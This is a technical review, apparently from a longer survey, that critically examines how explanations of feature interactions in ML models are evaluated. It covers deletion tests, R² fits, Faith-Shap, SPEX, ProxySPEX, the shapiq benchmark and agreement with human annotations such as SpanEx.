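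**Faithfulness.** Single tokens had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons, token pairs in five and span pairs in none. On sufficiency, span pairs came first in seven and single tokens in three. The paper is inconsistent about whether high or low sufficiency scores are better. Its formula counts predictions that stay the same, which makes higher values better, but according to its chart captions, lower values are better. The appendix describes averaging prediction changes, which fits the captions.

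Token pairs based on Integrated Gradients mostly had lower comprehensiveness than randomly chosen tokens. On FEVER, both kinds of pairs did little or no better than random choices on sufficiency.

Neither faithfulness score measures whether tokens are paired correctly. Sun and colleagues pool the named tokens before masking them, and they acknowledge that this flattens the interactive explanations. Swapping partners between two pairs would leave the pool unchanged. The equal token budget also puts spans at a disadvantage in the deletion test, because spans include articles and prepositions while the single-token method selects only high-scoring tokens. In the retention test, spans may benefit because an unbroken phrase looks more like ordinary text than scattered words between masks do. The results help assess which tokens each method selects, but not whether the model combines them.

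Sun and colleagues used average precision to measure how well explanations agreed with human annotations of important tokens, token pairs and span pairs in existing datasets. They scored whole interactions and the tokens in them separately. The table gives average precision as percentages for BERT on SNLI.

| What has to match | Explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
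| Interactions | Span pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| Interactions | Token pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| Tokens | Span pairs | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| Tokens | Token pairs | 74.9 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Tokens | Single tokens | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

The interaction scores are the only ones in the study that fall when an explanation pairs the right tokens with the wrong partners. Attention-based spans scored 57.4 on interactions and 78.3 on tokens, and Sun and colleagues infer from this gap that pairing tokens in ways people find plausible remains difficult. But random choices show an even larger gap, 33.8 against 77.0, so most of the gap arises because interactions are harder to match than tokens. Attention-based spans beat chance by 24 points on interactions and by only 1 point on tokens.

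Span pairs had higher interaction scores than token pairs in all 12 comparisons across models and datasets. However, their random baselines were also higher, and each type had the larger margin over chance in six comparisons. At the token level, single tokens fell below their random baseline in 10 of 12 cases, span pairs in five and token pairs in four. The paper's conclusion that interactive explanations agree better with people than single tokens do is well supported, but its preference for spans over token pairs is less so.

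Sun and colleagues tested simulatability by training other models, called agents, to predict the original model's answers. One agent received the plain text. The others received the text with symbols around the important tokens and a number showing which tokens or spans belonged to the same interaction. The table gives the gain in F1 score, in points, over the agent without explanations. Each cell lists the results for Shapley, attention and Integrated Gradients, in that order.

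| Model and dataset | Span pairs | Token pairs | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 3.2 / 2.0 / 4.2 | 1.9 / 0.6 / 1.1 | 2.7 / 1.0 / 1.3 |
| BERT, FEVER | 3.8 / 5.2 / 5.1 | 2.6 / 3.9 / 4.3 | 3.9 / 2.2 / 1.7 |
| BART, SNLI | 7.9 / 7.4 / 6.6 | 3.6 / 4.3 / 4.7 | 8.3 / 1.5 / 5.9 |
| BART, FEVER | 7.2 / 2.7 / 1.8 | 5.5 / 2.5 / 1.3 | 6.7 / 1.6 / 0.7 |

By these figures, span pairs helped most in 10 of the 12 comparisons, although the paper's text counts nine. Token pairs helped more than single tokens in only five. When Sun and colleagues instead appended the explanation to the end of the text, span pairs helped most in only two of the six comparisons for BERT, down from five.

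The agent can at least see the pairing here, but the experiment doesn't show that it used the pairing. Each agent for span pairs saw only the top pair, so it had no other pair to confuse with that one, and the benefit may have come from marking a coherent phrase. When explanations list several pairs, a control with shuffled partners would help separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of marking a phrase.

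**Complexity.** The last property is the entropy of the scores, −Σ P ln P, where P is each item's share of the total absolute score. Low entropy means that a few items dominate. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that people will find the explanation easier to understand. For BERT on FEVER, token pairs had an entropy of 3.07 to 3.15, close to the maximum of 3.18 and above the 2.98 for random scores. Span pairs ranged from 2.22 to 2.90 and single tokens from 2.22 to 2.76. Token pairs had the highest entropy in nine of the 12 comparisons. The measure doesn't account for whether an explanation is true or how long it is. An explanation that puts all its weight on one false pair of ten-word spans has an entropy of zero, the best possible value.

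Sun and colleagues conclude that span pairs outperform the other types on most measures. That may be a good reason to show people spans, but it is weak evidence that the spans correspond to interactions in the model.

### Tests that use the pairing

Attempts to test groups of words more directly go back at least to 2020. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presented HEDGE, which repeatedly splits a text at its weakest interaction until only single words remain. The paper's main deletion score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top k per cent of words. HEDGE scored 0.479 for BERT on short film reviews with 20 per cent of words deleted, ahead of 0.464 for leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it.

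These scores use only the single words at the bottom of HEDGE's hierarchy, so they test its importance formula but not its interactions. Chen and colleagues also noticed that leave-one-out sometimes scored best when they removed few words, and suspected this was because its criterion matched the metric. Zhou and Shah later proved that leave-one-out is optimal for a test that removes only the most important word.

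Chen and colleagues introduced the cohesion score to test interactions. They move the words of the most important span to random positions in the sentence and measure the average fall in probability over 100 such shuffles. Every word stays in the text, so a word's own effect largely remains if it doesn't depend on position. On short reviews, their method scored 0.124 with BERT and 0.020 with an LSTM. An earlier hierarchical method, ACD, scored 0.015 with the LSTM.

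The cohesion score comes closer to testing interactions, but it tests whether word order matters. A model that ignores order could contain a large product term for "not" and "good" and still have a cohesion score of zero. Scattering a span can also break up other phrases, so a fair test would compare the result with that of scattering a random span of the same length.

A newer test lets the pair scores choose what to delete. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, studied models such as CLIP, which rate how well a caption matches an image. Their method, FIxLIP, gives a score to each word and image patch and to every pair of them. The scores form a prediction for any partial input M:

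v̂(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ, summed over the inputs and pairs in M.

For every size k, the evaluator finds the set of k inputs for which the explanation predicts the highest output and the set for which it predicts the lowest. The evaluator runs the model on both sets, and the score is the sum of the differences between the two outputs over all sizes. If all pair scores are zero, the sets are the k inputs with the highest and lowest individual scores, as in ordinary insertion and deletion curves. With nonzero pair scores, the best set of three inputs need not include the best two, so a ranking of single inputs can no longer reproduce the sets.

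For the two-pair function, a correct explanation gives 1 to (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) and 0 to everything else. At k = 2, its highest prediction is for a true pair, where the output is 1, and its lowest is for one input from each pair, where the output is 0. Other values of k contribute nothing, so its total is 1. If an explanation instead gives 1 to (x₁, x₃) and (x₂, x₄), its highest prediction is for a pair whose true output is 0. With ties broken at random, its total averages −1/2, while an explanation that gives the four inputs equal individual scores averages 0.

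The large drop from deleting x₁ and x₃ is no longer a problem here, because the correct explanation predicts it. Deleting two inputs does the most damage when it breaks both pairs. Baniecki and colleagues show a similar effect with a photo of a smiling man and child. FIxLIP's deletion removes the face patches but keeps the words "man", "child" and "smiling", and the model then rates the image and caption as dissimilar.

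In tests on 1,000 image–caption pairs, FIxLIP had better curves than single-score methods and XCLIP, an earlier method that scores only pairs of a word and a patch. However, the curves test the whole formula, so a method can do well on them without especially good pair scores. Baniecki and colleagues also combined four images into one and checked whether the pair scores linked each word with the right image. XCLIP did best, scoring 0.92 for four objects, against 0.81 to 0.86 for variants of FIxLIP and at most 0.37 for single-score methods. Baniecki and colleagues attribute XCLIP's poor results on the curves to the effects it leaves out, which are those of single inputs and of pairs within the image or within the caption.

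The search for the best sets is another source of error. Trying every set is impossible with 49 patches and a caption, so Baniecki and colleagues build the sets greedily, one input at a time. If the search misses a better set, the error counts against the explanation.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests run the model on altered inputs, and a model may react to the alteration itself rather than to the loss of information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) made this objection well known with an experiment on single pixels. (This Hooker is not the statistician behind the ten-input test function.) When a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photos were replaced with the average colour, the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5. A new network trained on such images reached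 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information. Lost information therefore explains at most 13 of the 76 points that the first network lost.

A model's reaction to deleted inputs can distort the ranking of explanations. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 inputs, four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking of the inputs, which put those four last. When they deleted inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining after each deletion, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs.

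For text, the ranking of methods can depend on how words are removed. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) compares HEDGE with L-Shapley, which estimates Shapley values for single words from their neighbours. Replacing the top 10 per cent of words in short film reviews with a padding token gave an AOPC of 34.3 for HEDGE and 31.9 for L-Shapley. Deleting the words instead gave 34.0 and 38.8. Switching from padding to deletion also reversed the ranking at 20 per cent, and at both percentages on a second dataset.

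The objection also applies to the four-corner difference, D. Suppose a model's confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6 when any one word is masked and stays at 0.6 when a second is masked. Then D = 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.3 for every pair of words. However, measuring D with all other inputs present requires removing at most two inputs. Retention gave the right answer in the two-pair example, but it removes almost all the inputs, so the objection applies to it more strongly.

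Hooker and colleagues respond by also removing inputs from the training data and retraining. This takes a lot of computation. They made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. The retrained network also differs from the one the explanation describes. They answer that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs very probably mattered to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may have carried the same information.

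Retraining doesn't solve the pairing problem either. Suppose x₁ to x₄ are independent, each equal to 0 or 1 half the time, and the target is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The best possible model has a mean squared error of 3/16 without x₁ and x₂, and 4/16 without x₁ and x₃, so x₁ and x₃ still appear to be the more important pair even though they don't interact.

Janizek and colleagues avoided this by removing interactions instead of inputs. They simulated a target as the sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten features, removed interactions in the order each method ranked them, and retrained the model. Error rose fastest when they used the ranking from Integrated Hessians, for all five types of interaction they tried. They could remove single interactions because they knew the separate terms of the simulated target. With real data, there is no obvious way to remove an interaction and keep both of its inputs,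 so this version loses the main advantage of deletion tests, which is that they can be used on real data.

An alternative that takes less computation is conditional replacement, which fills each gap with something that fits the rest of the input. Zhou and Shah mention using BERT to fill in missing words, but they delete the words in their own experiments. With ten fillings for each incomplete input, calculating D takes 31 model runs instead of four. The filling model can also put back the removed word or insert a synonym, making an important word appear not to matter. Conditional replacement can also give a non-zero D to a pair that includes an input the model ignores, as in the earlier example with X₂ and X₃.

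Baniecki and colleagues reduce the problem in another way. FIxLIP computes its scores by fitting the model's outputs on many masked inputs, and it keeps each word or patch with probability p. A higher p means lighter masking and more natural inputs. Setting p = 0.7 improved the curves where less than half of the input was missing, while p = 0.3 improved them where more than half was missing. This method needs no retraining, but the evaluator has to decide how much masking is relevant, and that decision can change which explanation scores best.

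## Predicting the model's output from the explanation

FIxLIP's insertion and deletion curves check an explanation only on the partial inputs that it ranks highest or lowest. A broader test treats the explanation as a small formula and uses it to predict the model's output on inputs with random parts masked. The prediction for a partial input M is a constant plus the scores of all the sets that lie within M. The evaluator runs the model on the same partial inputs and computes

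R² = 1 − Σ [v(M) − v̂(M)]²/Σ [v(M) − v̄]²,

where v(M) is the model's output, v̂(M) is the prediction and v̄ is the average output over the test masks. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact, 0 for a formula that always returns the average, and negative for a formula that does worse than that. The test masks should be new, because a formula with enough terms can reproduce any outputs that someone fits it to.

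### AND and XOR

Two inputs have only four masks, so we can work out the best additive formula by hand. AND returns 1 if both inputs are present, and XOR returns 1 if exactly one is.

| Inputs present | AND | Best additive formula | XOR | Best additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

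For AND, the best additive formula is −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2. It is off by 1/4 on each of the four inputs, so the squared errors add up to 1/4. The squared distances of the outputs from their average add up to 3/4, which gives R² = 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3. For XOR, no additive formula does better than the constant 1/2, so R² is 0.

An explanation with no interaction can therefore get an R² of 0.67 on a function that is purely a product. Because a high R² doesn't show that a method found an interaction, the gain over the best additive formula is more informative. Adding a term for the pair raises R² to 1 in both cases, a gain of 1/3 for AND and 1 for XOR. With two inputs, the best additive formula misses each output by a quarter of the four-corner difference D, so the gain is D²/4 divided by the total variation. In the "not good" example, where D was −1.4, the best additive formula reaches 0.57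 and the interaction term adds the remaining 0.43.

Unlike the usual deletion tests, this test also depends on which inputs an explanation pairs. For f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the best additive formula has an R² of 2/3. Adding terms for the two true pairs raises it to 1, but adding terms for (x₁, x₃) and (x₂, x₄) leaves it at 2/3, whatever their scores. An explanation that gives each of these false pairs a score of 1 and everything else 0 has an R² of 1/3.

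The gain can still miss interactions if the formula's order is too low. In the majority vote of three inputs, D for each pair is 1 in one context and −1 in the other. The best additive formula has an R² of 3/4. Adding terms for all three pairs does not increase it, and only a term for the triple raises it to 1.

### Faith-Shap as a best fit

Some interaction indices come from this kind of prediction in the first place. Tsai and colleagues define Faith-Shap of order ℓ as the set of scores E that minimises

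Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²,

where the outer sum runs over all partial inputs S, and the inner one over all sets T within S that have at most ℓ members. The weight μ(S) says how much an error on S matters. With p inputs, s of them present, Faith-Shap uses weights proportional to

(p − 1)/[C(p, s) · s · (p − s)],

and infinite weights for the empty and the full input, so the formula has to be exact there. Tsai and colleagues prove that among all indices that minimise a weighted error of this form, only Faith-Shap satisfies the four Shapley axioms extended to interactions. The infinite weights are what make the scores add up to the total change in output. Equal weights for all partial inputs give a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which gives up that property for a rule about what happens when two inputs merge into one.

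At order 1, Faith-Shap is the ordinary Shapley value. Its formula must match the function exactly when no features are present and when all are, and this lowers R² for both AND and XOR. For AND, both Shapley values are 1/2, and the predictions are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. With the four masks weighted equally, R² is 1/3, half that of the best additive formula. For XOR, both Shapley values are 0, so the formula predicts 0 everywhere and R² is −1.

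A method that minimises an error will look good when the evaluator measures the same error. If the scores are exact, no other formula with the same terms can do better on that measure. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, measured an R² with Shapley weights for explanations of increasing order. Faith-Shap necessarily improved with every order, and they note that it is optimised for this metric. The Shapley-Taylor index and k-SII did not always improve. The formulas do differ in how well they predict, but Shapley-Taylor's single scores are meant to show what each input does alone, and a poor fit is not evidence that they fail to do so. k-SII with pairs minimises an error whose weights differ slightly from those in the R², yet it consistently predicted much better than Shapley values alone.

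### Sparse interactions in long texts

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf need a score for every set up to the chosen order, which becomes impractical for long texts. SPEX avoids listing every set by assuming that few of them matter. It represents the model's output as a weighted sum of parity terms, one for each set of inputs. A parity term is +1 if an even number of the set's inputs are present and −1 if an odd number are. Each term's coefficient measures how much the term contributes to the output.

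SPEX chooses masks so that a Fourier transform of the model's outputs gives sums that each mix many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. To identify the set of inputs that a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX runs the model again with certain inputs switched between masked and present. A switch reverses the sum's sign if it affects an odd number of inputs in the set, so the signs from a series of switches identify the set. An error-correcting code lets SPEX recover the set even when small coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums and looks for more.

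In the main experiments, each explanation took 16,128 model runs for the shortest inputs and 43,008 for the longest. That is a lot, but far fewer than the 166 million triples of words in a 1,000-word text.

*SPEX* reports tests on 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which require operations such as counting or sorting. The inputs were words in the reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. A small DistilBERT classifier rated the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from 2024, answered the questions. For the questions, the explained output was the probability that the model would produce its original answer. The table gives average R² on 10,000 random masks per text. The single-score column shows the better result of LIME and Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values are the best additive fit when all masks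 count equally, so the gain is close to the quantity that separated AND from XOR.

| Data and length | SPEX | Best single scores | Gain | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.12 | – | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
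| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 | – | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.63 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – | −0.31 |

A higher R² can come with a smaller gain from interactions. SPEX predicts the model's output better for the longest reviews than for the short DROP passages, but interactions contribute more than twice as much for those passages. For DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, the interactions that SPEX found contribute almost nothing.

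The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random test mask had usually been part of the fit. A review of 14 words has 16,384 possible masks, and SPEX requested 21,504 runs for it. The longer texts don't have this problem. Faith-Banzhaf did about as well as SPEX when it scored every set up to the highest practical order. On the shortest HotpotQA questions, it could score sets of up to four sentences and reached an R² of 0.84, against 0.87 for SPEX. With 32 to 63 sentences, it could score only single sentences and pairs, but its R² was slightly higher than that of SPEX (0.59 against 0.57). The main advantage of SPEX is that it still runs when the other methods can't.

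Shapley values score very low partly because of the mismatch seen with XOR, since the test gives almost no weight to the two inputs they fit exactly. Errors in estimating the Shapley values probably contribute too, especially for long texts.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model runs needed for the same R² by about a factor of ten. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. It then extracts the parity coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full set. The experiments used 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a text of 256 words. Running time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the image–text model CLIP.

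Across film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned photos, ProxySPEX had an average R² about 15 to 25 per cent higher than the LASSO, a regression that gives each input one score and sets many of the scores to zero. The gap widened with more runs because the LASSO stopped improving. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the largest number of runs tested.

Both papers also use the fitted formula to choose which inputs to remove. SPEX did about as well as second-order methods on short reviews, and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA texts with 32 to 63 inputs. On longer texts it beat the single-score methods. Removing the inputs chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those chosen with the LASSO. Like other deletion tests, these evaluate the set of removed inputs, not how the explanation pairs them. Butler and colleagues also treated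 the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B as inputs and removed some of them. The pruned models answered more history questions correctly when the heads were chosen with ProxySPEX than with the LASSO, which is useful whether or not the interactions are right.

ProxySPEX relies on large interactions being accompanied by smaller ones within them. To check this, Butler and colleagues took the largest parity terms, removed one input at a time from each set, and counted how often the smaller set was also among the largest. The share was above 80 per cent on film reviews and captions, but some of this comes from using parity terms. The product x₁x₂x₃ has eight parity coefficients of equal size, one for every subset, so the share would be 100 per cent for a function that is a single three-way product. The assumption fails for XOR, where a tree gains nothing from its first split. In Butler and colleagues'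 simulations, boosted trees did poorly on functions with a few interactions and no smaller ones inside them.

According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), the purpose of applying SPEX to HotpotQA is to show that the model reasons from facts in different documents. The paper treats a gain of 20 per cent over single-score methods as verification of descriptive accuracy. The gain shows that sentences affect the answer jointly, but not that the model combines different facts, because two redundant sentences that state the same fact also interact. An evaluator who wants evidence of combined facts has to check which sentences interact and with what sign.

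### Which masks to test on

R² depends on how much of the input the evaluator hides. Suppose each of two inputs is present with probability q. The best additive formula for AND then has an R² of 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.18 for q = 0.1, 0.67 for q = 0.5 and 0.95 for q = 0.9, even though the function and its interaction are the same in all three cases. With light masking, an AND looks almost additive because most masks hide at most one of the two inputs.

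With many inputs, a formula can fit nearly all masks and fail on the one input that somebody wanted explained. Take

f = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ + 5x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

with every input present half the time. The best additive formula has an R² of 0.99. When all ten inputs are present, the model returns 15 and the formula predicts about 10. The ten-way product is non-zero for only one mask in 1,024, so missing it costs almost nothing in the test, although it accounts for a third of the output on the original input.

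Long texts make this worse. If each word of a 1,000-word review has an even chance of being hidden, 95 per cent of masks hide between 469 and 531 words. The R² of 0.71 for the longest reviews therefore measures how well the formula predicts the classifier's output when about half the words are missing. It does not measure how well the formula predicts when only three or four words are missing, which is closer to what most people expect of an explanation of one review. The removal tests partly fill this gap because they start from the full text.

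Faith-Shap gives much more weight to partial inputs with exactly one input present or exactly one absent. With 20 inputs, these receive about 30 per cent of its total weight, leaving aside the two partial inputs it must fit exactly, compared with 0.004 per cent under equal weights. In the ten-input example, Faith-Shap would match the output of 15 exactly, but this would introduce errors on other partial inputs.

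No choice of masks is correct for every purpose. Masks that leave most of the input intact are suited to explaining why the model gave this output, but they make interactions hard to see and provide little information about the effect of removing a whole paragraph. As with FIxLIP's keep probability, which explanation is better can depend on the amount of masking. A single R² hides this, but reporting R² separately for light, medium and heavy masking would at least show it.

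### Different formulas with the same fit

A perfect R² on every possible mask doesn't determine what the interactions are, because every function of present and absent inputs can be written exactly in AND terms, OR terms or parity terms. AND terms are products like x₁x₂, and OR terms are 1 if any input in a set is present. The table shows how many terms, excluding the constant, are in each version of a function of two inputs.

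| Function | AND terms | OR terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| OR | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| XOR | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The OR function can be written with AND interactions as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which has two positive main effects and a negative interaction, or with OR interactions as a single positive interaction. Both versions are right for all four masks, so they have the same R², but they would give a reader different ideas of what the model does.

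The usual tie-breaker is to prefer the version with fewer terms. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) relies on a proof that a formula of AND and OR terms can match a language model's output for all 2ⁿ masked versions of a prompt with n inputs. AND terms alone can reproduce any function if there is one for every subset, so the match on its own is not evidence about the model. The number of terms needed is an empirical question. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 or 5 per cent of interactions reproduce the outputs on all masked inputs with minimal error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which a small number should be enough. One is that interactions among very many inputs contribute nothing, which would not hold for a long conjunction like those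 in the Archipelago functions.

These findings make it plausible that short formulas can describe language models well, at least on prompts with few enough inputs to try every mask. They don't show that only one short formula fits. SPEX also gets good fits with few terms, but it uses parity terms instead.

Nearly equal fits are a more common problem than exact ties. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with all masks weighted equally, a formula with only single-input and pairwise terms has an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86, although no two inputs have any effect without the third. Most values in the SPEX table are below 0.86, so explanations that fit this well could still be wrong about the order of the interactions.

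Translating one kind of term into another can also magnify errors. With equally weighted masks, a parity formula's average squared prediction error equals the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients, so a high R² guarantees that the coefficients are accurate overall. But the AND score of a pair is four times the sum of the parity coefficients of every set that contains the pair, and many small errors can add up. *SPEX* cites this sensitivity to noise as a reason not to search for AND terms directly.

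### Accuracy of computation

An algorithm that estimates an interaction index can also miscalculate it, and the shapiq benchmark tests for this. Muschalik and colleagues collected 100 "games", each a combination of an application, a dataset and a model, and derived 2,042 configurations from them. For every game with up to 16 players, they ran all combinations of players, at most 65,536, and stored the results so others can compare an estimate with the exact index without running the models again. For larger games, they used decision trees and synthetic functions whose exact values can be calculated without running every combination.

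The games come from 11 applications, some of which don't involve features. In data valuation, for example, the players are training examples and the output is the accuracy of a model trained on them. Muschalik and colleagues ran the algorithms with a range of budgets and evaluated them by mean squared error and Precision@5, here the share of the five largest exact scores that the algorithm also ranked in its top five.

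No algorithm performed best in every application. Regression-based algorithms such as KernelSHAP-IQ did best at explaining individual predictions, while SVARM-IQ, which groups partial inputs by size, did best at valuing data and choosing models for an ensemble. Muschalik and colleagues attribute this to differences between the applications. In data valuation, a model's accuracy depends strongly on how many training examples it gets, so grouping by size helps. The individual predictions had mostly low-order interactions, which suit regression, whereas data valuation had more high-order ones. Rankings of algorithms from one application therefore don't reliably apply to another.

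None of this tests whether an index is a good explanation. For the majority vote, the exact Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, so an algorithm that returns these zeros has no approximation error. The resulting explanation of order 2, k-SII, consists of three single scores of 1/3. Its R² is 2/3 when all masks count equally, while the best formula without interactions reaches 3/4. An interaction explanation can therefore have no approximation error and still predict the model worse than a well-chosen set of single scores.

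ProxySHAP, the most direct successor to ProxySPEX, has mainly been evaluated with this kind of test. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues presented it in May 2026 in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Like ProxySPEX, it trains trees to imitate the model. It calculates the chosen index exactly for the trees and can then add an estimate of the index for the trees' errors. Without that correction, the result describes only the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model.

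Thies and colleagues mainly measure error as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared exact scores, so an algorithm that returned zero for everything would score 1. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. The correction helped most for pairs in small games, but for larger games and higher orders, its sampling noise could add more error than the correction removed. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

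They also point out that many of the tabular models in their tests were boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based imitation. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks and synthetic functions, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result. No exact values were available for CLIP, which had around 60 to 72 words and image patches per example, so they compared the methods by R² and by the area between insertion and deletion curves on 200 image–caption pairs. ProxySHAP again did best, and the correction took about ten times as long without improving the explanations.

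## Agreement with human annotations

Evaluators can also ask people what the right explanation would be. Annotators read an input and mark which parts belong together, or rate what a phrase means. The evaluator then scores an explanation by how closely it matches their answers.

A high agreement score shows that an explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people find reasonable. It does not show that the explanation is faithful to the model, because the annotators never looked at the model. According to the online catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the comparison tests faithfulness if the process that generated the data allows only one reason for each answer and the explanation is compared with that reason, but plausibility if the labels come from human judgement. Either way, the evaluator assumes that a model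 with accurate predictions reaches them for the intended reasons.

### Sentiment and image labels

In their 2020 Archipelago paper, Tsang and colleagues compared explanations with three sets of reference scores. They used ResNet152, an image classifier, and a BERT model trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences in which people also rated individual phrases.

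- Phrase correlation compares a method's score for a phrase with the human rating of that phrase on a five-point scale.
- Word correlation compares a word's score with its coefficient in a linear model trained on the same reviews, which ignores word order. This reference comes from a second model and only indirectly from people.
- Segment AUC uses photos from MS COCO, in which people outlined and named the objects. It is the probability that a region showing the class the model predicted scores higher than a region showing something else.

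| Method | Word correlation | Phrase correlation | Segment AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Sampling Occlusion | 0.768 | 0.794 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Drop after deletion | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.754 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.168 | −0.018 | 0.530 |

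Sampling Occlusion is a method for text that can score only runs of neighbouring words.

The table covers only the top and bottom 10 per cent of each method's scores, so each method was evaluated on phrases selected by its own scores. Some methods were also too slow to score anything larger than a pair. Leaving out the middle 80 per cent raises correlations. For example, it would raise a correlation of 0.5 to 0.72 if scores and ratings followed a normal distribution. Tsang and colleagues report similar results when they keep more of the scores, so the selection probably doesn't explain how the methods rank.

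The larger problem is that a phrase's sentiment rating doesn't measure how its words interact. Suppose "superb" and "moving" each raise a model's output by 1 alone and by 1.5 together, while "dull" and "clumsy" lower it by the same amounts. People rate the first pair as positive and the second as negative. ArchAttribute gives the pairs +1.5 and −1.5, which match the ratings perfectly. The four-corner difference D is 1.5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.5 for the first pair and +0.5 for the second. Both values are correct, but their correlation with the ratings is −1. For "not good", however, D and the rating are both negative. A mixture of such phrases could easily produce a correlation near zero, like the −0.018 of the Shapley interaction index.

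Because ArchAttribute scores a phrase by its total effect, its phrase correlation comes close to measuring how well BERT rates short phrases. A better classifier would raise the correlation whether or not the words in those phrases interacted. Integrated Gradients, which does not score interactions, reached a correlation of 0.737, far above all three interaction indices.

The word scores also suggest a problem with how the indices were estimated. For a single word, the Shapley interaction index is the ordinary Shapley value. Shapley-Taylor also gives the Shapley value at order 1, and at any higher order it gives the word's effect on its own, which is what ArchAttribute computes. With exact calculations and the same blanks, Shapley-Taylor should have tied with one of the two, but it scored 0.754, compared with 0.168 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.809 for ArchAttribute.

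Image labels have the same weakness as phrase ratings. An outline of an object shows where it is, but not whether its parts interact. *SPEX* explains a vision-language model's description of a photo of a dog playing with a basketball. Parts of the dog had negative interactions because each part adds less when another is already visible. If an evaluator used an outline of the dog as the reference, these negative scores would count against the explanation.

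Tsang and colleagues wanted scores that readers would find sensible, and their results support the claim that ArchAttribute produces them. The results are not evidence that its detector finds the right interactions, or that the Shapley indices find the wrong ones.

### SpanEx

In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) collected labels for the interactions themselves. Their dataset, SpanEx, contains 3,865 examples from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, which test whether one text entails or contradicts another. For every example, three professional annotators linked spans in the first text to spans in the second and classified each relation as synonym, antonym or hypernym (a broader term), with a separate label for each direction of a hypernym.

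For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", an annotator links the two subjects as antonyms, and then the two verb phrases. These are high-level spans, the longest that still fit a relation. The annotator also marks low-level spans within them, such as "women" and "men". Exact word matches were added automatically as synonyms, and spans without a partner were labelled "danglers".

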